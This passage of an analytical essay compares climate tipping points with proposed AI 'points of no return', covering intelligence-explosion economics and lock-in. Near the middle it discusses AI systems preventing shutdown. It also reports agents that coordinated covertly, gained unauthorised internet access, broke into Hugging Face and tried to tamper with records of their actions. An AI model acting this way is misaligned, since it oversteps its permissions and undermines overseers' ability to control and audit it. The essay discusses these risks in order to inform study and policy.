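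With no outside push, the terms balance at −1, 0 and +1. The system can rest at −1 or +1 because it returns there after a small disturbance. At 0, a small disturbance sends it towards one or the other. Lenton (2025), in *Why some tipping points may be positive for the planet*, introduces this idea with a person leaning back on a chair at the exact point of balance, where a small nudge determines which way the chair falls. A system below 0 therefore ends up intact, at −1, and a system above 0 ends up lost, at +1.

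As μ rises, the intact state and the watershed move towards each other:

| Push (μ) | Intact state | Watershed | Lost state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 1.13 |
| 0.385 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 1.15 |
| 0.4 | none | none | 1.16 |

They meet when μ is √(4/27), or about 0.385. Above that value the intact state no longer exists, and x climbs to the lost state. Lowering μ back to 0.3 doesn't undo this, because the lost state still exists at 0.3 and the system stays in it. The system jumps back only when μ falls below about −0.385, where the lost state vanishes, and the gap between 0.385 and −0.385 is the hysteresis.

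Bdolach and colleagues convert μ into degrees by setting 0 at the pre-industrial temperature and 0.385 at the element's threshold. If Greenland's threshold is 1.5 °C of warming, the ice in the model would return only once the planet was 1.5 °C colder than in pre-industrial times. That figure is only illustrative, because the equation is symmetrical and real ice sheets may not be. But other evidence also suggests that the ice would regrow only at temperatures below the threshold for losing it. According to the 2022 review, ice fully covers Greenland only when warming is below about 0.3 to 0.5 °C, although an existing ice sheet can survive at higher temperatures.

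A random shock can also tip a system before μ reaches 0.385, which researchers call *noise-induced tipping*. At μ = 0 the shock has to move x by 1.00 to carry it over the watershed, but at μ = 0.3 a shock of 0.45 is enough.

*Rate-induced tipping* depends on how fast conditions change. A forest might survive 3 °C of warming over a thousand years, because heat-tolerant species could gradually replace its trees, yet die back if the same warming took a century. The equation above can't show this effect, because its intact state stays below the watershed however quickly μ moves between −0.385 and 0.385. A possible example is carbon-rich frozen soil, in which microbes give off heat as they break down plant remains. If the region warms fast enough, that heat could build up and thaw more soil, an effect researchers call the "compost bomb".

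### Crossing, no return and damage

People often treat three moments as one. The system crosses its threshold, the change becomes unavoidable, and the damage arrives.

Suppose μ jumps from 0 to 0.425, which is 0.04 above the threshold. The system passes its tipping point immediately, while x is still −1 and nothing looks different. If μ then drops back to 0 before x passes the watershed at 0, the system recovers. Reaching the watershed takes 9.8 units of time, so people have that long to save the system after it passes its tipping point. After that, x takes only another 1.5 units to reach +1, so in this model half of the damage happens very quickly, once it is too late to prevent it.

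The last chance also depends on how far people can lower μ. They have about 8.4 units of time if they can only lower it to 0.3, and about 10.4 if they can lower it to −0.3. A point of no return therefore includes an assumption about what people will be able to do later, just as a commitment does.

Paul Ritchie, who co-wrote the Abrams paper, has studied such overshoots with several other mathematicians and climate scientists. They found that a slow system can briefly cross its threshold without tipping, but that the time it can stay there shrinks as the excess grows. The same equation shows both effects. The table gives the longest time that μ can stay above the threshold before dropping back to 0 if the system is not to tip. It also converts the excess into degrees for an element that tips at 1.5 °C.

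| Excess above 0.385 | Equivalent warming above 1.5 °C | Longest safe stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 °C | 21.8 units |
| 0.04 | 0.16 °C | 9.8 units |
| 0.16 | 0.62 °C | 3.9 units |

When the excess over the threshold quadruples, the time that can safely be spent beyond it falls by somewhat more than half. Very close to the threshold, the reduction is almost exactly half.

How long a unit lasts depends on the system. If one unit were a year, the system could safely stay at 0.16 °C of excess for about ten years, and if it were a century, for nearly a thousand years. These figures illustrate the pattern and don't predict the fate of any real ice sheet. Bdolach and colleagues caution that their version of the model may be unsuitable for projecting how long a change would take.

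Greenland's past also suggests that how long warming lasts matters. *Status of Earth system tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the Global Tipping Points Report 2025, compares two warm periods between ice ages. The ice sheet partly collapsed about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago, when the planet was up to about 1.5 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times. It lost more ice, and may have collapsed entirely, about 420,000 to 395,000 years ago, when the planet was up to about 2 °C warmer. The chapter attributes the larger loss mainly to the longer warm period, though the temperature estimates for both periods are very uncertain.

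### Greenland, the Atlantic and coral reefs

Some tipping elements would take thousands of years to change and others about a decade, so a fifty-year overshoot could be harmless for a slow element and disastrous for a fast one. Three of the best-studied elements differ in almost every respect. The 2022 figures below come from the review by Armstrong McKay and colleagues.

| | Greenland ice sheet | Atlantic overturning circulation | Warm-water corals |
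|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate of threshold, 2022 | 1.5 °C | 4 °C | 1.5 °C |
| Range, 2022 | 0.8–3 °C | 1.4–8 °C | 1–2 °C |
| Global Tipping Points Report 2025 | 0.8–3.4 °C | may already be past its threshold | 1.2 °C (1–1.5 °C) |
| Time to complete | 10,000 years (1,000–15,000) | 50 years (15–300) | about 10 years |
| Return | tens of thousands of years, in much colder conditions | possible, since it has switched abruptly in the past | probably needs cooling to below 1.2 °C |

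The top of the Greenland ice sheet is cold because it is high. As the surface melts, it sinks into warmer air and melts faster, and below a certain height this continues even if the planet stops warming. The whole sheet holds enough water to raise sea level by about 7 metres.

Estimates of the ice sheet's threshold vary between models. Three models that Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed in 2022 gave thresholds of about 1.5, 1.6 and 2.7 °C. A fourth, which simulated the ice and the atmosphere together, showed no single threshold for collapse, but some of the loss became irreversible once the sheet had lost enough ice to raise sea level by 3.5 metres. The 2025 chapter raised the top of the range to 3.4 °C because a newer study found that the ice would melt almost completely at 3.2 to 3.4 °C.

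Losing the whole ice sheet would take at least about a thousand years, so warming could exceed the threshold temporarily without causing the full loss. A much smaller or shorter overshoot may be enough to lose part of the ice. The chapter cites a 2024 simulation in which southern Greenland lost ice equal to more than 0.4 metres of sea level, about 6% of the total. Growing all the lost ice back took tens of thousands of years and required greenhouse gas concentrations below their pre-industrial level.

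The Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries warm surface water north, where it cools, sinks and returns south at depth. The northward flow also brings salt, which makes the water denser and helps it sink. Rain and meltwater dilute the salt, so less water sinks and the weaker flow brings even less salt. A collapse could cool parts of the North Atlantic region by 4 to 10 °C and disrupt the monsoons in Africa and Asia.

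The AMOC's threshold is very uncertain, with estimates ranging from 1.4 to 8 °C. The AMOC collapsed at between 1.4 and 2.5 °C in a few runs of two older climate models, while other models showed a gradual decline. The IPCC considers a collapse this century unlikely, but it also judges that such models tend to make the AMOC too stable. Most of them also leave out meltwater from Greenland. Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies*, a summary from the 2025 report, states that scientists cannot rule out that the AMOC has already passed a tipping point. This is a weaker claim than saying that it probably has, and it does not give a new, lower estimate of the threshold.

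Warm-water corals depend on algae that live inside them, and in very hot water they expel the algae and turn white. They can recover from one bleaching, but not if the next heatwave comes too soon. When the corals die, seaweed can take over the reef and stop new corals from settling. Each reef has its own threshold, but researchers treat corals as one tipping element because heatwaves can push reefs across a whole region past their thresholds at about the same time.

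In the bleaching event that began in 2023, 84% of the world's reefs had experienced enough heat to cause bleaching by April 2025. In October 2025, McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta answered "yes" in *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A* when asked whether corals had breached their tipping point. They reasoned that long-term warming, then about 1.35 °C, had passed the central estimate of the threshold, 1.2 °C, and that the single year 2024 had been hotter than the upper estimate, 1.5 °C. But passing a central estimate makes it likely, not certain, that reefs have passed the real threshold, and one hot year isn't a long-term average. McField and colleagues add that they are "not saying everything is now lost". They call for quickly bringing warming back below 1.2 °C, and eventually to 1 °C, while reducing overfishing and pollution.

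Some researchers suspect that projections for corals are too pessimistic. A 2024 review that the chapter describes found that scientists disproportionately cite the methods that predict the worst losses. Laboratory results also suggest that many coral species in the Indian and Pacific Oceans could adapt to warming within the limits of the 2015 Paris Agreement, which aims to keep warming well below 2 °C and preferably to 1.5 °C. Adaptation may be harder on real reefs, where corals also face pollution and disease.

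A fifty-year overshoot would therefore be short for Greenland and very long for coral reefs. For the AMOC, it would last about as long as the collapse. Returning to 1.5 °C in 2100 after decades above it might still save most of Greenland's ice, but many reefs would probably be gone.

### When one element tips another

These systems also affect one another. For example, meltwater from Greenland weakens the AMOC, and a weaker AMOC cools Greenland, which helps preserve its ice.

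To study such links, Bdolach and colleagues connected six copies of the equation, one per element, and drew each threshold at random from the 2022 ranges. At least one element tipped by 2 °C of warming in 95% of the simulations. When they kept the links very weak, the share was still 85%, so most of the result follows from the ranges they started with. They also assumed that every temperature within a range was equally likely, though nobody knows whether that is true.

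The links had more influence on how many elements tipped together. With links of all strengths, about 55% of the simulations had a cascade of three or more elements by 2 °C, compared with about 1% with the weakest links. When Bdolach and colleagues let each collapse change the global temperature, cascades of five elements fell from 9% to 6% of simulations, mainly because a collapse of the AMOC would cool the planet by about 0.5 °C.

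### Is "tipping point" a useful term?

Climate scientists disagree about whether to keep using the phrase "tipping point". Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, argue that it now covers too much. Researchers have applied it to the AMOC, clean energy prices and food waste. Even within climate science, it combines properties that don't always occur together. The loss of an ice sheet, for example, is irreversible and self-reinforcing, but it isn't abrupt by human standards.

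They also object to the word "point". In at least some climate models, the AMOC collapses in one run but not in another, even though greenhouse gases follow the same path in both. If chance decides the outcome, there is no single temperature at which the circulation must collapse. The equation with two resting states can behave the same way, since a random shock may or may not carry the system over the watershed at μ = 0.3. This is a reason not to quote a single critical temperature for the AMOC, but it is no reason to think a collapse less likely. Kopp and colleagues accept that the AMOC may have two alternative states.

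Their most practical complaint is that many people have come to think of 1.5 °C, a target that governments negotiated, as a physical threshold. If scientists knew that several ice sheets and reefs would tip at exactly 1.50 °C, governments would have good reason to make an enormous effort to stop at 1.49 °C. In the 2022 review, four of the sixteen elements do have a best estimate of 1.5 °C, but each of their ranges spans at least a full degree. Kopp told the environmental news site Grist that scientists could lose credibility if the world passed 1.5 °C and nothing obvious happened.

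Kopp and colleagues also doubt that the phrase moves people to act. They cite a survey experiment in which some participants read about steady climate change and others about tipping points. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how controllable they thought climate change was. That is only one experiment, and they present their claim that tipping points encourage fatalism as a hypothesis for others to test.

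Lenton replied in Grist that tipping points are "real and are well established", and that the critics had misrepresented efforts to define them. In his experience, the phrase helps people understand the risk. He still considers tipping points probably the biggest risk of climate change, because the damage is widespread, abrupt and irreversible. That description fits a collapse of the AMOC fairly well, but it fits the loss of Greenland's ice less well, because the ice would take at least a thousand years to melt. This difference partly supports Kopp's complaint.

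Abrams, Lenton, Armstrong McKay and colleagues want to keep the term "tipping point" but define it more strictly. They reserve it for changes with a self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold, and *persistence*, meaning that the system doesn't return by itself when earlier conditions are restored. By this standard, the spread of smartphones was not a tipping point, because it had feedbacks but no sharp threshold. They prefer "persistence" to "irreversibility" because people can sometimes reverse a change that wouldn't reverse by itself, for example by dredging polluted mud from a lake.

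They also accept that a threshold is rarely a single number. Estimates of how much of the Amazon people could clear before the forest collapsed have often centred on 40%. Abrams and colleagues argue that the forest might survive losing 50% in a cool, wet climate but collapse after losing 20% in a hot, dry one. Reducing deforestation can therefore help protect the forest even while the world fails to control warming.

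This answers much, but not all, of the complaint about vagueness. The 2022 review, which Lenton and Armstrong McKay also co-wrote, allows for reversible tipping points as a special case, whereas the 2026 definition requires persistence. The newer definition also does little to help governments set targets, because a threshold that moves with rainfall and deforestation is harder to turn into a temperature limit than a fixed one.

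Kopp and colleagues argue that identifying a tipping point is useful to a government only if officials can say what they would do differently on learning that the world was about to cross it. They find that for most tipping elements, the only proposals beyond cutting emissions faster are drastic ones, such as reflecting sunlight away from the planet. Where a temporary overshoot is survivable, removing carbon dioxide from the air may be a less drastic option. If an ice sheet can survive a century above its threshold but not five, a government has a reason to develop carbon removal that it wouldn't have if crossing the threshold made the ice sheet's loss inevitable.

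### Hansen's point of no return and the missing cliff

James Hansen, who led climate research at NASA for many years, helped to popularise "tipping point" in a 2005 lecture about collapsing ice sheets, but he has since given up the term. In *Runaway Climate*, a draft book chapter from March 2026, he complains that Lenton and others now apply it to many changes that would reverse if the planet cooled. He prefers "point of no return", meaning the moment when an ice sheet's collapse becomes unavoidable.

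Hansen thinks this moment could come soon. In his view, the ocean's overturning circulation could shut down within decades and speed up the loss of ice, and he accuses the IPCC of relying on models that respond too slowly. The chapter gives no temperature or date for the point of no return and leaves most of the supporting evidence to later chapters, so it gives readers little to check. Hansen doesn't think the danger justifies panic, because the climate responds slowly enough to leave time for prevention.

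The Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank, seems to contradict him in *There Is No Climate Tipping Point* (2023). The essay argues that the effects of climate change will worsen gradually rather than abruptly at an imminent threshold. People who expect such a threshold may give up, or may reject any measure that takes longer than a few years, such as building new nuclear power stations. The essay says humanity "will always have chief agency over the climate".

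But the essay is about the planet's temperature, while Hansen is worried about ice. The Breakthrough Institute accepts that Thwaites Glacier in Antarctica could pass a threshold and lose ice irreversibly over centuries. Hansen, for his part, doesn't expect the whole planet to warm out of control. He puts the combined gain of the main climate feedbacks at 0.7 to 0.75. A doubling of carbon dioxide would cause 1.2 °C of warming without feedbacks, and the total with them is

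1.2 °C ÷ (1 − g)

which comes to between 4 and 4.8 °C. That is a great deal of warming, and more than most scientists expect, but it comes to an end. Warming would run away only if g reached 1. He also withdraws the runaway scenario in his own 2009 book, which he had inferred partly from a climate model that broke down at extreme levels of carbon dioxide.

The 2022 review supports the essay's claim about temperature. The complete loss of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the death of the whole Amazon forest and a collapse of the northern permafrost would together add less than 0.8 °C of warming, over periods from decades to thousands of years. Human emissions would cause much more warming, 2 to 3 °C under the policies in place at the time.

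Controlling the temperature isn't enough to control everything that depends on it. Cutting emissions in 2060 will still make the planet cooler than it would otherwise have been. But if southern Greenland's ice has melted by then as it did in the 2024 simulation, getting all of it back would also require removing enough greenhouse gas to bring the concentration in the air below its pre-industrial level, and keeping it there for tens of thousands of years.

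## Do AI points of no return describe real thresholds?

Greenland's ice sheet may have a point of no return because its surface sinks into warmer air as it melts, which speeds up the melting, and because people can cool the planet only slowly. To judge whether any point of no return proposed for AI resembles Greenland's, it helps to ask what changes, what feedback drives the change and what prevents people from reversing it.

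Most of the proposals describe people losing influence over AI, which could happen without any threshold. The proposal with the clearest mathematics, which concerns AI that speeds up AI research, does have a threshold, and economists have tried to measure it. Crossing it would make progress faster, but not irreversible.

### The day it becomes too late

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, defined the point of no return as the day when people working to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it significantly. Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thinks this day could come years before any AI holds political power. He gives three examples:

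- A company has built a superhuman AI and still keeps it confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe. Rivals will soon build and release their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger.
- Weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and are improving faster than safety methods. They earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow them down.
- Persuasive AI has made public debate so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI companies to take the risk seriously.

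The company with the confined AI runs out of time, which requires no feedback. The economic example could involve feedback if the owners of AI systems spend their profits lobbying for weaker rules, which then bring them more profit. The persuasion example could too, since factions with more money and data can build better persuasion tools and use them to gain more of both. Kokotajlo doesn't estimate how strong these feedbacks are, so we can't tell whether they would run away or die out. In all three examples, people can't turn back because others are unwilling to stop.

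A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay objected that people lose influence continuously, so any single date for a point of no return is "a mere approximation". On this view, people lost a little influence when OpenAI was founded, and a little in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on the problem.

The commenter added that a point of no return depends on what people are able to do. Suppose someone wants to catch a dropped ball in a net, and the ball gains about 10 metres per second of speed every second. If the net breaks at 20 metres per second, the last chance to catch the ball comes after two seconds, and if it holds up to 40, after four. Nobody can use this deadline to choose how strong the net should be, because the deadline depends on the net's strength.

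Kokotajlo largely agreed. He replied that he had defined the date for a particular group of people and relative to their current influence, so whatever they lost in 1960 doesn't count.

The objection also applies to ice sheets, since the last chance to save one depends on how far people can later lower the temperature. But once someone specifies that limit, the equation with two resting states gives a date for the last chance. Nobody has a comparable equation for political influence. Its loss may be more like the percentage of climate options lost, which usually rises gradually and can fall again.

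Influence over AI can also grow. Another commenter pointed out that people have less time to change course each year but also understand the danger better. In July 2026, six years after the essay, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors wanted the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown". He evidently still thought people could change the outcome.

Kokotajlo's essay can change a decision even if there is no threshold. He argues that if powerful AI is coming soon, slow career plans make little sense, because it may be too late by the time they produce results. If influence halved every five years, for example, work that took effect in 15 years would achieve an eighth of what the same work could achieve today, which is a good reason to start early.

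### Unable or unwilling to switch it off

Some people distinguish a *hard* point of no return from a *soft* one. Past the hard point, AI systems can prevent people from switching them off. Past the soft point, people could still switch them off but no longer want to, because their economies, armies or personal relationships depend on them. The soft point could well come first, and passing it might be almost as difficult to reverse.

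Past the hard point, the AI system's own resistance is a clear obstacle to return. A failed attempt by operators to shut the system down would be a clear sign that the point had been passed.

The soft point could involve a feedback loop. As a business relies more on AI, it employs fewer people who can do the work without it, which makes the AI harder to give up. But political will can recover. A government that refuses to restrict AI this year might change its mind after a disaster or a wave of unemployment, which would mean it had not passed a point of no return. Defenders of the idea reply that they mean a more permanent condition, in which AI has captured governments and companies so thoroughly that nobody has an independent will to govern it. This answers the objection but makes the soft point hard to detect, because a government that may still change its mind looks the same as one that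 never will.

GPT-4o is a small test of the soft point of no return. OpenAI replaced the model in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025, but so many users missed it that the company brought it back for paying customers. Their attachment reversed a shutdown, as the soft point requires, but only for about six months, because OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026. The case also involved a company's customers, and an AI system that a power grid or an army depended on would be much harder to shut down.

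### Many small harms

Kokotajlo's examples all involve a struggle over powerful AI. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) also considers a slower route to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. Under its *decisive* hypothesis, an abrupt event causes the catastrophe, typically through the actions of a superintelligent AI. Under its *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock makes it collapse.

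She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hack smart refrigerators and mirrors and use networks of these devices to attack power grids. Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society might survive any one of these problems, but together they leave it fragile.

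Kasirzadeh borrows from research on tipping points, including the 2008 paper by Lenton and colleagues that defined tipping elements. In the process she describes, a small disturbance grows as it spreads through a network and finally pushes the whole system into a different state. She also describes a possible feedback in which a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with still more surveillance. This feedback would run away only if each round were larger than the one before.

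She leaves the location of the threshold to other researchers, and suggests that they set it using risk assessments, past trends, expert opinion and regular monitoring. People can set a speed limit this way, but researchers have to find a tipping point, because it exists whether or not experts agree on it.

Kasirzadeh compares the build-up of AI harms to that of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor. But tonnes of carbon dioxide add up because they all trap heat in the same way and much of the gas stays in the air for centuries. AI harms such as a data breach, a fake video and a lost job have no common unit, and society can recover from some of them.

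Suppose, to simplify, that society starts with 100 points of resilience. AI disruptions remove 5 points a year, and people repair a tenth of the total damage each year. The damage then levels off at 50 points, where repairs match new harm. If people repair a fifth, it levels off at 25. Whether society collapses depends on the rate of repair and on how much damage society can withstand, and nobody has measured either.

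The hypothesis could still affect decisions. If Kasirzadeh is right, people who work against fraud, surveillance or unemployment also reduce existential risk. They would have more in common with people who worry about superintelligence than either group usually assumes.

### Boundaries that move

In March 2026 the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group announced "Silicon Boundaries", a concept it had developed with Theia Finance Labs, in *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns*. A Silicon Boundary is the point at which AI's contribution to social instability outweighs its benefits. The researchers consider nine areas, including mental health, democracy and financial markets, and warn that crossing a boundary could trigger "irreversible tipping points".

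A point where harms exceed benefits isn't itself a tipping point. On a busy road, each extra car eventually delays other drivers by more than its own driver gains. Congestion doesn't become self-reinforcing at that point, and traffic recovers when some of the cars leave. To show that crossing a Silicon Boundary is irreversible, the researchers would have to identify a feedback and something that prevents a return. They do suggest that crossing one boundary can make others easier to cross, and they plan to develop indicators and study causes over three years.

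Jakob Thomä, who runs Theia Finance Labs, acknowledges that Silicon Boundaries aren't fixed, and that better regulation, stronger institutions and digital literacy move them further away. He sees relatively clear physical thresholds in climate change, such as 1.5 and 2 °C. But those two figures are policy limits, and estimates of the physical threshold for Greenland's ice range from 0.8 to 3.4 °C.

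Some physical thresholds also move. The Amazon forest's may move as the climate becomes hotter and drier, but Abrams and colleagues give rough figures for how far. Without such figures for a Silicon Boundary, researchers could explain any outcome by saying that the boundary had moved closer if society became unstable, or farther away if society stayed stable.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) offers a more testable model of dependence on AI. In its model, when AI passes a critical level of performance, people leave the work to it and their own ability collapses instead of declining steadily. Taking the AI away doesn't quickly restore that ability, because how fast people learn depends on how much of it remains.

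Suppose only one doctor in a thousand can still read an X-ray unaided, only doctors with the skill can teach it, and their number grows by 10% a year. Half of all doctors would have the skill again after about 65 years. If one doctor in ten had kept it, reaching half would take about 17 years.

The paper estimates, more pessimistically, that a society that delegated a skill for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover it. Real societies might do better, because they also have textbooks and recordings. But the model includes a quantity, a threshold and an obstacle to return. Researchers could test it by taking AI tools away from workers and measuring how quickly the workers improve. The model also supports holding regular "fire drills" in which people work without AI.

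### AI that improves AI

AI companies increasingly use AI to develop better AI. If AI did all the research, better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which could improve the software again. But good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Economists describe the balance with r, the number of times the software's capability doubles each time the total amount of research doubles. If r is 2, a doubling of research makes the software four times as good, which is more than enough to offset the extra work the next doubling requires, so progress speeds up. If r is 0.5, the software becomes only about 1.4 times as good, and progress slows down. If r is exactly 1, capability grows at a steady percentage rate.

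Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use this equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. The number λ shows how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at once, and β shows how quickly ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, E grows in proportion to A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to

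A^(λ−β)

This rises as the software improves only if λ is greater than β, that is, only if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

Chan and colleagues average estimates from three fields of AI research to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The table compares their case with two others that have the same β but a smaller λ.

| r | Each doubling takes | Ninth doubling | All nine doublings |
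|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 76% as long as the last | about 2 weeks | about 17 months |
| 1 | as long as the last | 4.5 months | about 3.4 years |
| 0.61 | 31% longer than the last | about 3.3 years | about 12.5 years |

After nine doublings, the software is 512 times as good in every case. When r is 1.39, progress is by then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

The threshold at r = 1 resembles the one for a climate feedback, which runs away only if its loop gain exceeds 1. Below the threshold, however, a climate feedback dies out, while software keeps improving more and more slowly.

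### Is r above 1?

Chan and colleagues took the average of estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who studied past progress in the three fields. Ho and Whitfill's central values for r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but only one of the three 90% intervals is entirely above 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

Estimates of r could be too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers in each field, which is a rough proxy. Computing power also grew rapidly over the same years, so they may have credited researchers with gains that came from extra chips, which would make r look too high. Most estimates also leave out post-training and better tools, which could make r look too low.

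Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that a single r hides the difference between efficiency and capability. Efficiency determines how much research a chip can do on tasks that AI has already mastered, while capability determines what share of research tasks AI can do at all. Treating all progress alike implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli doubts this and measures the two kinds of progress separately.

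Progress accelerates only if the returns to efficiency and the returns to capability both exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, tasks that still need people slow everything else, and if only capability improves, companies have to spread the same chips over more and more tasks. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of his simulations.

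The odds of an explosion are close to even, mainly because nobody knows how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates differ about tenfold. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) instead ask whether the feedback already sustains itself. They calculate that each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating without extra people or chips. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on the index than Opus 4.7.

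Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, the productivity of Anthropic's staff probably rose by an average of no more than 9% per point. This estimate comes from a survey in which staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive, since 1.09^16 is about 4. A 15% gain per point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high, but they also find that the benefit per point is rising.

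Cunningham and colleagues measure a feedback that still depends heavily on people. Their result is compatible with an r of 1.2 to 1.9, which describes what would happen after AI had taken over all AI research.

AI's share of the work is growing quickly. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development that AI carried out with only broad human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing used to run AI on internal coding grew 100-fold in six months.

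These figures show that AI is taking over more of the research, but they don't measure r. If the 26% were a share of working time and AI did that part instantly, the other 74% would take as long as before, so research would be only about 35% faster. Some of the remaining work is still difficult for AI. For example, GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

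### Will a shortage of chips prevent it?

Researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to run AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments and other training.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether extra AI researchers can make up for a lack of chips. If they can't, a fixed number of chips limits how much research even unlimited AI researchers can do. An intelligence explosion would then require new ideas to become so much easier to find that human researchers could have caused one without AI's help. If extra AI researchers can make up for a lack of chips, for instance by designing experiments that need fewer of them, an explosion remains possible.

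The available data point both ways. Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion looks impossible if useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs. Small experiments might not reveal what works in a very large model, but researchers already use tiny experiments to make some predictions and could get better at it. Tadepalli's simulations leave out shortages of chips for experiments and training, so they can't settle the question.

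AI might also speed up only part of the work. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's computing to zero, training still needs half as much computing as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", because progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

### Faster is not the same as irreversible

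If r did rise above 1, AI progress would accelerate, but nothing in the equation would prevent people from stopping it. The feedback needs working data centres, which their owners can switch off, whereas ice that has sunk into warmer air keeps melting even if everyone wants it to stop.

Acceleration would also end eventually. Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, though nobody knows how much progress is possible first. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes another constraint, the *generation time*, which is how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes. AI can redesign some of its tools in seconds, but improving pretraining takes months, and designing new kinds of chip-making machines takes decades. Ord expects each process to have a minimum time. Progress would speed up while AI shortened the generation time, then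 continue at a fast but steady percentage rate, and finally level off.

How dramatic the acceleration looks can depend on the measure. In Ord's example, a system fails once in 100 tasks, then once in 10,000, and finally never. The average number of tasks between failures rises from 100 to 10,000 to infinity, while the success rate rises only from 99% to 99.99% to 100%. He sees a similar problem with the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time. Tadepalli's estimate for capability depends on this measure, which is another reason to treat the estimate cautiously.

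Still, acceleration could make other irreversible changes more likely by leaving people less time to prevent them. In the case where r is 1.39, the software gets two to three times as good in the first six months, but about 50 times as good in the last six. A government that needs six months to agree on a rule would have a reasonable chance of acting in time if it started early, but very little if it waited for clear proof.

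Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare before any explosion begins. They suggest requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, and developing ways to pause particular AI research projects in data centres. Ord mentions limits on how much capabilities may increase in a month. Political resistance could also slow progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

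Acceleration would become a point of no return only if something else stopped people from intervening. AI systems might escape their operators' control, or people might lose the expertise to notice and fix problems. A company or government with a large lead might also become too powerful for anyone else to restrain.

There is some evidence that escape is a danger. In 2026 OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents hacking tests to complete separately. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions. This shows that AI agents can get past some controls, but it doesn't show that people were unable to stop them. Whether future systems could keep running against their operators' wishes is a separate question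 from whether r exceeds 1.

Journalists use the language of tipping points more loosely. In September 2026, *TIME* published Perrigo's *The AI Tipping Point*, with a summary about the industry's "growing alarm" and the struggle to act on it. The headline and summary don't state a threshold. Perhaps the industry's willingness to act is about to tip, but they don't indicate how much alarm that would take or whether the alarm could fade again.

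## How does AI lock-in arise, and could it be undone?

Lock-in is one way people could lose the ability or the will to change course on AI. Economists worked out how it arises by studying why one technology drives out another.

### How an early lead becomes permanent

The economist Brian Arthur showed that chance can decide which of two technologies takes over a market. His best-known account is *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), and the full model is in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

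Arthur starts from the fact that many technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, because manufacturers learn from experience and users benefit from one another. *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, gives the example of railway gauges. A railway benefits more from using a particular track width when more of its connecting lines use it too.

Suppose that around 1900 people are choosing between petrol and steam cars. Half of the buyers would value the first petrol car at 10 points and the first steam car at 5, and the other half would value them the other way round. Each car sold makes its type worth 2 points more to everyone, because there are more mechanics and better designs. Buyers arrive in random order, and each one picks the car that is worth more to them at that moment. One possible run looks like this:

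| Buyer | Prefers | Value of petrol car | Value of steam car | Buys | Petrol's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | petrol | 10 | 5 | petrol | 1 |
| 2 | steam | 7 | 10 | steam | 0 |
| 3 | petrol | 12 | 7 | petrol | 1 |
| 4 | petrol | 14 | 7 | petrol | 2 |
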